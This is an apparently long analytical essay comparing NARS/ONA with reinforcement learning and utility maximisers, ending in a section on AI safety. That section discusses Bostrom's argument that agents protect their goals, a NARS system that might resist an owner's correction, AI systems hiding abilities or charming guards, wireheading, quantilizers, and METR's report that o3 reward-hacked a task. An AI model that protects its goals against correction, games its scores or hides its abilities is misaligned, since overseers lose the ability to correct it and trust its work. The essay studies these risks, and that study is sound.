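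Another possible reason is the Q-learner's discount factor of 0.1, which makes a reward ten steps away count for one ten-billionth of an immediate one. With a factor of 0.9, it would count for about a third. Stopping level with the ball brings a reward only when the ball arrives, so a learner that gives later rewards almost no weight has little incentive to do it. The correction that the Q-learner passed back to earlier steps also shrank to 8% of its size with each step, whereas ONA could connect an action to an outcome anywhere within its last 20 events.

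Reinforcement learners can also keep track of relevant history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes learners that infer a small automaton from experience and use it to add the missing information to the state. Hammer argues that merging states in this way wouldn't solve the problem in Pong, because the lasting effect comes from an action that the observed state doesn't include. Adding the last movement command to the state would be a simpler remedy. Repeating the full game with that addition, and separately with a discount factor of 0.9, would help show which explanation is right.

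The study is also limited in what it can show about general systems. Hammer built ONA, one of the two systems compared, and chose the inputs for both. Those inputs left little to learn, since the Q-learner's table needed only 12 entries for Space Invaders and 24 for the grid robot. The goal also stayed fixed, which suits Q-learning, and Hammer switched off ONA's ability to learn longer sequences of events to make the comparison fair.

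### Seven more tasks

In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Beikmohammadi and Magnússon ran ONA and a Q-learner on seven tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. The study followed Beikmohammadi's course project, *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (2022). The 2023 study is more independent than Hammer's comparison, though they thank Hammer for advice and proofreading.

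Over ten runs of 100,000 steps, the Q-learner did better on CliffWalking, Taxi and FlappyBird. ONA did better on the versions of FrozenLake, in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. When the ice is slippery, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. ONA still learned to cross, but the Q-learner didn't succeed reliably. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon present the results as curves without final scores and conclude that the two methods performed about equally well on average.

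The Q-learner received every reward and penalty, while ONA received a signal only when it completed the task. In CliffWalking and Taxi, agents lose points for mistakes and for every extra step, so ONA lacked information that the Q-learner had. FrozenLake rewards an agent only for reaching the goal, so the two systems received equivalent feedback there, and ONA did better. Xu's anti-goals might let ONA learn from penalties too.

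In FlappyBird, the Q-learner did better than ONA despite having less information. ONA received two numbers that described the bird's position, but the Q-learner received only their sum, so it could not always tell different positions apart.

The Q-learner's failure on slippery ice may be due to its settings. In theory, tabular Q-learning finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state. This Q-learner explored less over time, on a schedule, so if it hadn't found a good route early on, it was unlikely to find one later. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon chose the settings that worked best on average across the tasks, and they accept that other settings might have helped. ONA used its default exploration settings, and needing less adjustment is an advantage for a system that has to accept tasks its designer didn't foresee.

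### Learning from consequences

Psychologists test animals by rewarding some responses and not others, a procedure called *operant conditioning*. In *Machine Psychology*, Johansson (2024) gave ONA three tasks of this kind. Each trial presented symbols in different positions, and ONA had to choose between two operations, "left" and "right". Each block had 12 trials.

In the first task, ONA had to choose the side on which a particular symbol appeared. It was right no more than half the time before training, but by the second training block it was right every time. It stayed at 100% in three further blocks without feedback.

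In the second task, ONA mastered the original rule after two blocks. Johansson then reversed the rule, and ONA was only 75% correct in the fourth block after the reversal. In a final test without feedback, it was correct in 22 of 24 trials.

In the third task, the correct choice depended on a sample symbol as well as on the symbols to the left and right. ONA began with hypotheses that were too simple, such as "if this sample appears, choose right". At first, these had higher confidence than hypotheses that mentioned both symbols. Mistakes then provided evidence against the simple hypotheses, and ONA used the more specific ones instead. After six blocks of training, ONA chose correctly every time in the test.

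These experiments show that ONA can learn from consequences and correct itself, but not that it learns better than other systems, because Johansson tested no others. The tasks are also small. The first has only two arrangements and two operations, so a Q-learner would need four table entries.

A later experiment is harder for a table-based learner. In *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, a review of their own research, Johansson and Hammer (2026) describe a task in which ONA had to choose the option that matched a sample. They trained it with green and blue, then tested it with red and yellow, and it chose correctly every time. ONA had formed a rule with a variable, roughly "if the sample and the left option have the same colour, choosing left achieves the goal". A Q-learner with a separate entry for every combination of colours would have to guess when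 red first appeared.

This is evidence that NARS can generalise from a few examples, but its designers had prepared much of the solution. ONA already had a mechanism for introducing variables, and its input named the colour at each position. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (2025) extends the work to relations that depend on training rather than appearance. For example, a system might learn that A goes with B and B with C, then infer that A goes with C.

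### When the task or the goal changes

NARS's method of counting evidence can slow its adaptation to a changing world, which is where it should have its greatest advantage. After a hypothesis has succeeded 100 times, it must fail 100 times before revision lowers its frequency to 0.5. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 halves an entry after about seven unrewarded attempts, no matter how long the entry has been reliable. The Q-learner abandons an outdated habit sooner, but a short run of bad luck can also make it abandon a good one.

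In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of change with ONA and four reinforcement learners. Each had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Once a learner could keep the pole up for an average of 195 time steps over 100 attempts, the experimenters reversed the controls, so that "left" pushed the cart right. When the learner had mastered the reversed controls, they restored the original ones.

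Eberding and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions. They write in the abstract that only ONA regained its original level when the original controls returned, but in the discussion they write that two of the reinforcement learners, the Q-learner and a version with neural networks, reached the success condition faster after every reversal. The comparison was also uneven, since ONA had five runs while most of the others had 30. ONA's input distinguished 256 situations and the Q-learner's 2,592, while the remaining learners received exact measurements. ONA could also choose not to push the cart. The study therefore doesn't support a ranking of the systems, but its format is useful because it tests both how fast a system adapts and how much it retains.

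Reversing the controls changes what the actions do, but not the goal of keeping the pole up. Hammer argues that ONA should also cope well with a new goal, because it stores the effects of actions separately from its goals. Suppose a robot has learned that a red button turns on a light and a blue button plays music. If its goal changes from light to music, ONA can use what it has already learned about the blue button. A Q-learner trained with rewards for light has to learn new values.

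In one of Brady's examples, DriftNARS, the modified version of ONA, twice received the sequence "see food", "grab" and "have food", with no goal. When the program then gave it the goal of having food, it executed "grab". The example demonstrates one simple case and doesn't compare DriftNARS with another system. A reinforcement learner that also learns what its actions do and plans with that knowledge would be a stronger baseline than a Q-learner, since it could switch goals too.

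Hammer leaves tests with changing goals to future work, as do Beikmohammadi and Magnússon. None of these comparisons gave the systems equal computing time or tested them when computing time was short. They therefore provide little evidence about how NARS performs under the conditions Wang designed it for.

### The record of trained models

Systems trained by *gradient descent* have achieved far more than either ONA or tabular Q-learning. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Developers usually first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers or successful actions.

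Such training has also worked in games whose rules the system has to discover. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) presented MuZero, a program that learns the effects of its moves by playing and uses this knowledge to plan. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, and achieved higher average scores than earlier programs across 57 Atari video games.

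Language models have solved difficult problems that nobody had shown them before. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six new problems.

These results show that a system built by optimising a fixed objective can solve problems its designers never saw. But the designers knew what kind of problem to expect, and MuZero trained separately for each game. The results also don't show what such systems can do with scarce resources, because developers use enormous amounts of data and computation for training. They usually keep the weights fixed afterwards, so the model adapts to a new environment only through its context. NARS has no separate training phase and can run on very little hardware, but its published experiments use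 much simpler tasks.

### What training leaves in the system

The success of trained models shows that optimising an objective is an effective way to *build* a system. The finished system need not calculate utilities itself. For example, a program with a single adjustable number can be tuned to an objective without ever calculating a utility.

Suppose a program turns left with probability *p* and right otherwise, and receives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. Its weight θ sets *p* by the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is *p*, which rises with θ at the rate *p* × (1 − *p*). If θ starts at 0 and each training step adds four times this rate to θ, *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.73, then 0.86, then 0.91. After enough training, the program nearly always turns left.

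The program now behaves almost like a perfect maximiser, but all it stores is θ. It has no record of the rewards and doesn't compare the value of the two directions. If the reward moves to the right, the program will keep turning left until someone trains it further. A Q-learner trained on the same task with the same objective learns much the same behaviour, but it stores an estimated reward for each direction and chooses the direction with the higher estimate, so it calculates something like an expected utility.

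A large language model could contain either kind of mechanism, or both in different parts. Researchers can't tell which from its scores or from the consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. To find out, they would need to find an internal estimate of value, change it, and check whether the model's choices changed as predicted.

The record of trained models is therefore good evidence for one part of the maximising tradition, Russell and Subramanian's practice of judging a system's design by an objective outside the system. It is much weaker evidence for another part, the claim that an intelligent system must contain a fixed utility function and consult it when it acts.

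### Wang's critique of language models

Wang (2025) argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning* that language models can solve many reasoning problems without having a reasoning mechanism. The argument depends on distinguishing two things that people call rules. An *implication*, such as "If there is lightning, there will be thunder", is a belief about the world that a system can learn and revise. A *rule of derivation* lets a system conclude Q from P and "if P then Q". In NARS, the designers build in the rules of derivation, and the system learns the implications.

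In a dialogue published in 1895, Lewis Carroll showed why the difference matters. A tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but refuses to accept Q. Achilles adds another premise, that if both of these are true then Q is true. The tortoise accepts that too, but still refuses to accept Q. Adding premises never helps, because at some point a reasoner has to apply a rule, not just believe it.

Wang argues that a language model learns any inference rule it is taught as one more implication. The model can therefore imitate correct reasoning, but its conclusions are not guaranteed to be valid and are hard to justify or explain. Wang also says that language models are simple and efficient, and that they behave like humans in many situations. He notes that a model may fail on a slightly changed version of a problem it had solved, although a newer model usually fixes some of these failures.

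A defender of language models can answer that Carroll's regress shows only that a reasoner needs some procedure that runs automatically, not that a person must have designed it. A neural network also applies its weights automatically, without first accepting a premise about them. Wang himself holds that evolution gave natural systems their innate rules of inference, so training might produce such rules too. Wang would reply that neural networks have particular difficulties with this, such as letting one symbol stand for different things on different occasions and keeping the rules they learn consistent with one another.

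Later results count against a strong version of the critique. A model that could only repeat familiar patterns of reasoning should do badly on new olympiad problems, but two models reached the gold-medal standard a few months after Wang presented the critique. Some systems also produce reasoning that is easier to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three olympiad problems in 2024, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a separate program can check every step.

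The concern about reliability has held up better. The checker guarantees that AlphaProof's proofs are correct, and human experts had to mark the 2025 solutions, which the models wrote in ordinary language. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer, though newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. Wang's claim about mechanism remains open, because we can't tell from a high score how a model reached its answers. However, the critique is little help in predicting which problems language models can solve.

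### Combining NARS with language models

Language models can handle ordinary language, which NARS does poorly, and NAL has explicit rules that a program can check. In *PCRLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write out each step of an inference in NAL, including the premises, the rule and the conclusion's truth-value. A conventional program then checked the steps.

The experiment used small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Three copies of each model were trained, each on 100 examples covering a different third of the inference patterns. The test consisted of 100 two-step problems. Each problem used invented terms, so knowledge of the world couldn't help, and included two irrelevant premises as distractions.

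Combining the best first step from one copy with the best second step from another improved the results, especially for the smallest models. Larger models did better overall. But in many settings, the models gave acceptable answers to no more than 20% of the problems, even by fairly loose standards.

The scoring was strict because Li and colleagues multiplied the grades for each step, the connection between the steps and the final answer. A model that scored 0.8 on all four would get only 0.41 overall. The results show that small models with little training find it hard to follow NAL exactly, which fits Wang's critique. They provide little evidence about what much larger models could do.

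Other hybrids use NARS for the reasoning. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a system that translates reasoning problems from ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. ONA then runs for 20 cycles, and the system converts the frequency of ONA's answer into one of three labels.

The resulting benchmark includes a problem only if ONA's label matches the known answer, so it can test how well a language model translates but not how well ONA reasons. The system also labels a problem "uncertain" if ONA gives no answer, so ONA can pass a problem whose correct label is "uncertain" by failing to reach any conclusion in 20 cycles.

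### A fair test

Experiments so far have not tested most of the conditions on which the two traditions disagree. A fair test would give every system the same processor, memory and time per decision, and would repeat the comparison with several time limits. Someone with no stake in any of the systems would write the tasks after the developers had submitted their final code. All systems would receive the same raw input, because supplying a description like "enemy aligned" solves part of the problem for the system.

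The systems would face one continuous stream of tasks, with no separate training phase, and every step would count towards the score. The goal would change at unpredictable times, and each system would receive the new goal in a form it could use. Some earlier goals and conditions would return, as the original controls did in the cart-pole experiment, to test how much each system had retained. Besides ONA and a Q-learner, the competitors should include a reinforcement learner that plans with a learned model. A pretrained language model could compete in a separate category, with its training computation reported, because it would start with knowledge that the other systems lack.

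How often the goal changes could determine which system performs better. Suppose both systems begin with a success rate of 50%. One improves steadily to 80% over 50 steps and the other to 90% over 1,000 steps, after which each stops improving. If each goal lasts 10,000 steps, the slower learner averages 88% and the faster one 80%. If each goal lasts 200 steps and both systems start again at 50% with every new goal, the faster learner averages 76% and the slower one 54%.

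The test would also need a scoring rule, which the competing systems would not have to store. The test's designers would have to decide in advance how to score a system that understands a new goal but keeps pursuing an old one, as a system like NARS can.

If Wang is right about the value of designing for scarce resources, NARS should do better relative to the other systems as time limits tighten and goals change more often. If a reinforcement learner that plans keeps its lead under those conditions, the practical case for giving up a utility function will be much weaker.

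## Which design is safer: fixed goals or goals shaped by experience?

A system that understands a new goal but keeps pursuing an old one would lose points in a fair test of performance. In a machine powerful enough to resist correction, the same fault could do lasting harm. People who worry about maximisers fear a different fault, in which the designers specify the wrong goal and the machine pursues it exactly.

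### The exchange between Muehlhauser and Wang

In April 2012, Muehlhauser proposed to Wang that researchers speed up work on AI safety and slow work on AI capabilities, so that the first machine to surpass people would be safe. Wang rejected this, mainly because an adaptive system's goals change with its experience. Designers could fully control those goals only by controlling everything the system experiences, which Wang considers practically impossible.

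Wang concluded that a friendly AI would mainly result from "proper education, not proper design". Demanding a safe design, he said, is like requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. Education can't guarantee safety either, because even a system with good goals can cause damage through ignorance in a new situation. Designers could guarantee safety by fixing the system's goals, knowledge and resources, but Wang said they would then have an ordinary computer, not an intelligent system. He also doubted that people could agree on which goals to build in.

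Muehlhauser accepted that experience will change a system's *instrumental* goals, which it pursues as means to something else. But he expected advanced systems, including those that work under AIKR, to protect their *final* goals, which they pursue for their own sake. He added that if we know a capable system's final goal, we know roughly where its actions will lead, even if we can't predict each one. For example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to finish *Super Mario Bros* in half an hour would very probably succeed. The danger is that nobody knows how to state a goal that captures what people want.

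Wang and Muehlhauser also disagreed about which research should come first. Wang thought that nobody could figure out how to educate such a system before knowing how it works, and expected researchers to learn by interacting with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser answered that some problems, such as finding out what people want, don't require a working system. He asked whether Wang would also support making a bird flu virus deadlier, on the grounds that more research brings more safety. Wang replied that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down, and the exchange ended without agreement.

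### Why an agent might protect its goals

Muehlhauser took his argument from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future, such as removing plastic from a river.
2. The agent will do more for that goal in the future if it still has the goal then.
3. The agent compares possible futures by the goal it has now.
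4. It therefore has a reason to prevent changes to that goal.

Suppose an agent whose goal is to remove plastic will remove 100 tonnes if its goal stays the same. If someone changes its goal to planting trees, it will plant 10,000 trees and remove only 5 tonnes of plastic. The agent would do very well by its new goal, but it refuses the change because it values only plastic removal when it decides. This gives it a reason to keep the same utility function over time, which coherence arguments do not.

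Bostrom limits the argument to final goals and lists situations in which an agent might change even those. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what those goals are. It may also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

The remaining exception arises because storing and processing a utility function uses resources, which matters most for an agent that has few of them. Suppose part of the function affects one decision in a million and is worth 100 units when it does. Its average value is 0.0001 units per decision. If keeping it uses resources worth 0.001 units per decision, the agent does better to delete it. A shortage of resources, which is Wang's starting point, can therefore give even a maximiser a reason to change its final goals.

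### When no goal is final

In NARS, a derived goal can even suppress the goal it came from. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (Wang, Liu and Dougherty, 2018) acknowledges that this makes it hard to keep the system's behaviour in line with human interests. The users' goals come first in time, but they aren't final in Bostrom's sense, because the system doesn't judge everything else by them.

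Bostrom's argument may still apply in a weaker form, because its third step requires only that the agent have a goal when it chooses. Suppose a NARS robot wants a clean river, with the desire-value ⟨1; 0.9⟩. It believes that keeping this goal leads to a clean river, with the truth-value ⟨0.9; 0.5⟩. Deduction gives keeping the goal an expectation of 0.66, below the threshold of 0.7 used earlier. If experience raises the belief's confidence to 0.9, the expectation rises to 0.79 and the robot starts to protect its goal.

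For NARS, protecting its goals would be one derived goal among many, which could weaken or be outweighed by other goals, so it would probably protect them less reliably than a maximiser does. This doesn't necessarily make it safer. A maximiser that protects its goals at least protects the ones its designers wrote, while a robot running NARS would protect whichever goals were strong at the time, including goals that had come to conflict with the ones they once served. The robot might then resist an owner who tried to correct such a goal.

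Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a passage quoted in *Pei Wang: Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang agrees that a system will very probably form goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. But he notes that people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs. He proposes keeping such goals from becoming dominant rather than preventing them from forming.

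It may be hard to keep a NARS system from acquiring resources, because resources help with almost everything. Suppose one goal gives resource acquisition a desire-value of ⟨0.9; 0.4⟩, which corresponds to an expectation of 0.66. If five independent goals each give it the same value, revision raises the expectation to 0.81, which is enough for the system to act. Goals that oppose acquiring resources would lower the expectation, but designers or teachers would have to make sure that the system had such goals and considered them in time.

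### Safety by education

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang give the fullest case for education in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015). Nobody can hand-code all the knowledge a general system needs, so they expect any practical system to start like a baby, with little knowledge and few resources. At that stage, people can monitor it, reset it, confine it to a virtual world and choose what it learns. It won't yet be able to charm its guards or hide its abilities. They argue that even in the most extreme forecasts, no system goes from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, so people will have a chance to intervene.

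Teachers would emphasise peaceful ways of reaching goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. Bieger and colleagues think an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned. They also doubt that a system with limited resources and many competing goals would turn on people. It might be too busy to see people as rivals, or it might value them as partners. If it did consider an attack, it would have to take into account that it might fail and be destroyed, or that a more powerful AI might also be waiting to attack.

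These are good reasons to think people can manage a young system, but weaker reasons to trust a mature one. The risk of failure restrains a system only while failure is likely. The comparison with a baby also fits NARS better than it fits language models, which may learn a great deal about war and deception from enormous amounts of text before developers train them to behave well.

The Future of Life Institute describes a similar approach by the AI researcher Bas Steunebrink, who wants to grow an agent "from baby beginnings". Researchers would teach the system and test it in complex, unforeseen environments instead of relying only on a mathematical proof. Tests can reveal faults, but they can't easily rule out rare ones. A system that does something harmful in one situation out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Even if the system passed every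 test, researchers would know little about how it would behave in situations that differ from the tests.

### Is it reckless to build such a system?

One reader of the exchange between Wang and Muehlhauser commented that if making an AI safe is like educating a child, but with far more uncertainty about the result, then building one sounds "deeply irresponsible". The reader argued that children often grow up to be awful people, and that a machine would lack the predictable drives and physical limits that restrain most adults. In this reader's view, Wang had given a reason not to spend more on designing safe AI, but no reason to reject the other half of Muehlhauser's proposal, slowing work on capabilities.

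Another commenter answered that children, on average, grow up to be average people, and very few become tyrants. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The reply was that exceptionally intelligent people already exist and society doesn't fear them. This is weak reassurance, because even the cleverest person depends on other people and can't make copies of themselves.

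A stronger answer was that developers can control a machine's upbringing in ways that no parent can. They could read its thoughts, raise it in a controlled virtual world, and copy the systems that turn out well. But inborn nature limits what education can do. As another commenter noted, no amount of education would make people as self-sacrificing as worker ants. A machine might likewise lack whatever allows children to learn to care about others, in which case better teaching wouldn't help. Some commenters also doubted that cutting funds for capabilities research would stop progress worldwide, but that is an objection to the remedy and doesn't show that the systems are safe.

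In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty distinguish a system's built-in thinking mechanism from the beliefs and skills it acquires. They expect the mechanism to have an upper limit not far above the human level, so people will still understand in principle how the system works. But they set no limit on how much the system can learn to do, and they accept that knowing its design is not enough to predict how it will handle a task. People could therefore be unable to stop such a machine even if they understood how it thinks.

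The charge of recklessness depends on whether people could halt a system's development before it became dangerous. Bieger and colleagues say we should let an AI develop only as far as we are comfortable with. This requires developers to stop once they become uncomfortable, so in practice it is closer to Muehlhauser's proposal than Wang's 2012 replies suggest.

### How a small error grows

Fixed goals have their own danger, which increases with the power of the search. *New paper* (2015) illustrates this with a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute.

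Suppose a program scores trading plans by profit. Ordinary plans earn between 0 and 100, spread evenly. One plan in 10,000 crashes the market and earns 1,000. The score leaves out the damage from a crash, so it is wrong about only 0.01% of plans. The program examines a random sample of plans and chooses the one with the highest score.

| Plans examined | Average profit of the best ordinary plan | Chance of choosing a crash |
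|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.999 | over 99.9% |

Searching beyond the first 1,000 plans adds almost nothing to ordinary profits but makes a crash almost certain. Researchers call the strength of such a search *optimisation pressure*. As this pressure increases, the error in the score goes from having little effect on what the optimiser does to determining it.

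The example assumes that the worst plans get the best scores. If the score had undervalued some good plans instead, the program would only have missed them. Strong optimisation selects for plans whose scores are too high, so a designer can't expect overestimates and underestimates to cancel out.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), the paper that MIRI announced, proposes a milder way to optimise. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that human traders actually make. A *quantilizer* ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top share *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. If *q* is 10%, each plan in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was, and every other plan becomes impossible. No plan can become more than ten times as likely, so if harm is never negative,

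expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

Suppose human traders choose plans with the frequencies in the example, and a crash does $1 billion of damage. The traders' expected harm is 0.0001 × $1 billion = $100,000 per plan, and the quantilizer's is at most $1 million. A maximiser that can find any of these plans always chooses a crash, so its expected harm is $1 billion. The quantilizer still earns about 95 from ordinary plans, compared with 50 for an average trader.

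The limit applies to any harm that is rare enough in the trusted distribution, so the designer doesn't have to foresee the harm or include it in the score. The designer must still choose *q*. With a *q* of 1%, the average profit rises to about 99.5, but the harm can be 100 times what the traders cause. With a *q* of 0.01%, the quantilizer chooses only crashes, like the maximiser.

The guarantee also depends on the distribution of human plans. If ordinary plans already carry a small risk of an enormous disaster, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. A quantilizer also can't use a brilliant plan that people would never think of. And the limit on risk weakens if the system quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps and people take each with a probability of 1%, so the chance of all three is one in a million. A system that picks from the top tenth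 at every step could take each with a probability of 10%, which raises the chance of disaster 1,000-fold, to one in a thousand. The designer therefore needs to apply the method to whole plans.

### Do satisficing and limited resources protect us?

Simon's satisficer seems milder than a maximiser because it stops at the first satisfactory option. Suppose it accepts any plan that scores at least 90 and draws plans at random from the traders' distribution, where about one in ten qualifies. It will then choose exactly as the quantilizer does, so the same limit on harm applies.

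But satisficing determines only when the search stops, not which plans it examines first. A satisficer that starts with the highest-scoring plans will examine a crash first and accept it, since its score of 1,000 is satisfactory. Simon's chooser also raises its aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find. Raising the level from 90 to 99 reduces the share of acceptable plans to about one in 100, so the limit on harm rises from ten times to about 100 times.

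Limited resources protect people under the same condition. Choosing the best of ten random plans can't make any plan more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw, which is why the program that examined ten plans had only a 0.1% chance of causing a crash. But if the program has learned that disrupting the market is profitable, it may put such a plan among the first ten it examines. NARS gives higher priority to beliefs that have proved useful, so its search is designed to become less random as it learns.

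AIKR also limits a system's resources only relative to its tasks. A machine with a large data centre can still be short of time if its tasks are hard enough, and it may try to get more computers. A resource limit can make a dangerous plan harder to find, but it can also stop the system noticing the side effects of the plan it has found.

### Many goals instead of one

Wang's preference for many competing goals has support from psychology. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, describes how people hold several independent goals and switch between them when they achieve one, make too little progress, or are reminded of another by something around them. They also tire of suppressing their other goals, so they eventually leave even a pleasant and successful activity for something else. Muraven suggests giving machines similar controls, which would stop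 them from pursuing any goal to excess. A mistake in one goal would also do less damage because it would be one of many.

Muraven accepts that such a system would be easily distracted and less efficient. He expects that removing or changing a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail, and he counts this resistance to change as a strength. It protects a well-raised system from tampering, but it also makes a badly raised one hard to correct. Unlike Wang, he puts a few basic goals, probably unchangeable ones, at the top of the hierarchy.

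Having many goals makes a system safer only if the other goals can restrain a faulty one. If the system adds up its scores, nine goals worth at most 1 point each can't outweigh a faulty goal that offers 1,000. Other goals competing for the system's attention could still interrupt its pursuit of the faulty one, but some harm happens too quickly for an interruption to prevent it.

### Four ways for goals to change

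In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) compare goals that designers write by hand with goals that a system learns by association, as people do. They describe four ways a learning system's effective goals can change.

*Motivation drift* occurs when a system acquires new goals or preferences. For example, a person learns to like mushrooms, or to pursue money because it has led to other rewards. Goal alienation in NARS is another example. Designers can prevent motivation drift by fixing the goals and not letting the means to a goal become goals themselves.

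But this makes *representation drift* more dangerous. In this kind of drift, the goal stays the same but the system's understanding of it changes. A machine that has to make people happy may start with conventional methods and later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin better fits its definition of happiness. People have some protection because they come to value their subgoals for their own sake. A Christian who helps the poor for religious reasons may keep doing so after losing their faith. A NARS goal can also outlive its purpose, so a NARS system could keep a good habit after losing the belief that led to it.

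The remaining two are forms of *wireheading*, in which a system deliberately makes its goals easier to satisfy. In *motivation hacking*, it changes what it wants or what rewards it. Herd and colleagues compare this to being offered an implant that would produce lasting ecstasy. A person who judges the offer by their present goals refuses, because they would stop caring about those goals, while a person who adds up future rewards accepts. In *representation hacking*, the system makes it appear that it has achieved its goal. For example, a machine that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

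| Kind of change | Hand-written goals | Goals acquired by association |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | prevented | likely |
| Representation drift | possibly catastrophic | much reduced |
| Motivation hacking | less likely if the system judges outcomes by its present goals | a serious risk |
| Representation hacking | less likely if the goal's definition excludes simulations | hard to avoid |

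Judging every outcome by fixed goals takes a lot of computation, because the system has to predict the results of each action. Herd and colleagues think such a system might be too slow to compete with one that relies on learned associations. They suggest a compromise in which the system uses quick associations to direct its thoughts but makes full predictions before it acts.

NARS doesn't fit entirely into either category. It acquires goals from experience, but it derives them by reasoning about what leads to what. It is also open to representation drift, because a term's meaning in NARS depends on the system's experience with it. Even if a user's goal of making people happy never lost its influence, the system's concept of happiness would keep changing.

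### Slowing the change

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, seeks a middle position between fixed and freely changing goals. He doubts that designers can lock part of an advanced system, because the system could work around that part or persuade someone to change it. He would instead give the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change.

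One type of metagoal aims at stability. Let *G*(*t*) be the system's goals at time *t*, and let *d* measure the difference between two sets of goals. The metagoal asks that

*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)),

where *N* is a fixed period and *c* is less than 1. Each change must be smaller than the one before. If *c* is 0.5 and the goals have just changed by 8 units, the next changes must be below 4, 2 and 1 units, and all future changes together stay below 8. If *c* is 0.9, the total can approach 72.

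New experiences will keep disturbing the goals, so Goertzel expects the changes to settle at a small size rather than disappear. If *c* is 0.5 and each period's disturbances add 1 unit, the changes settle at 2 units per period, because half of the previous change is 1 unit and the new disturbances add another. If the changes all go in the same direction, the goals will have moved 200 units after 100 periods. A system can therefore change slowly and still end up far from where it began. To prevent this, a designer would also have to limit the distance from the original goals.

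Other versions let the metagoal change too, and then the measure *d* as well, with similar restrictions. A second type, *moderated goal evolution*, lets goals keep changing, but only at a modest pace. Goertzel suggests that a system could allow such change when it seems manageable and return to stability when too much is uncertain.

He presents the mathematics as a sketch, not a proof, and lists several ways it could fail. The system may put too little effort into the metagoal, a rare event may change its goals drastically, or *d* may miss the differences that matter. Self-modification may also gradually weaken the metagoal. In NARS, a metagoal could lose influence like any other goal. Because a metagoal controls only how fast goals change, it would slow the correction of a bad goal as much as the corruption of a good one. It gives teachers more time to notice a problem, provided they can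 still intervene.

### Score-seeking in trained models

Some evidence about flawed goals now comes from working systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models, including OpenAI's o3, had cheated on some of its tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a faster program for a calculation, but instead it found and returned the answer the scoring software had already worked out.

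This result supports the warning that capable systems will exploit errors in a score. It doesn't show that the model contains a fixed utility function or protects its goals, since training may simply have produced a habit of doing whatever passes the check. The result is also a warning for those who rely on education, because training a model with rewards is a kind of education, and rewarding only what a test can detect may teach the model to satisfy the test.

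No comparable evidence is known for NARS. Its published experiments used simple tasks, such as Pong, that offered few opportunities to cheat, but its design doesn't rule cheating out. Suppose a robot's goal is to get a thermometer to show 20 degrees, and it learns that putting an ice pack on the thermometer lowers the reading as reliably as opening a window. Deduction then gives both actions the same desire-value, although only opening the window cools the room. Researchers could offer ONA a shortcut like this over a long run, correct it whenever it cheats, and record whether it stops using the shortcut or chooses it more often.
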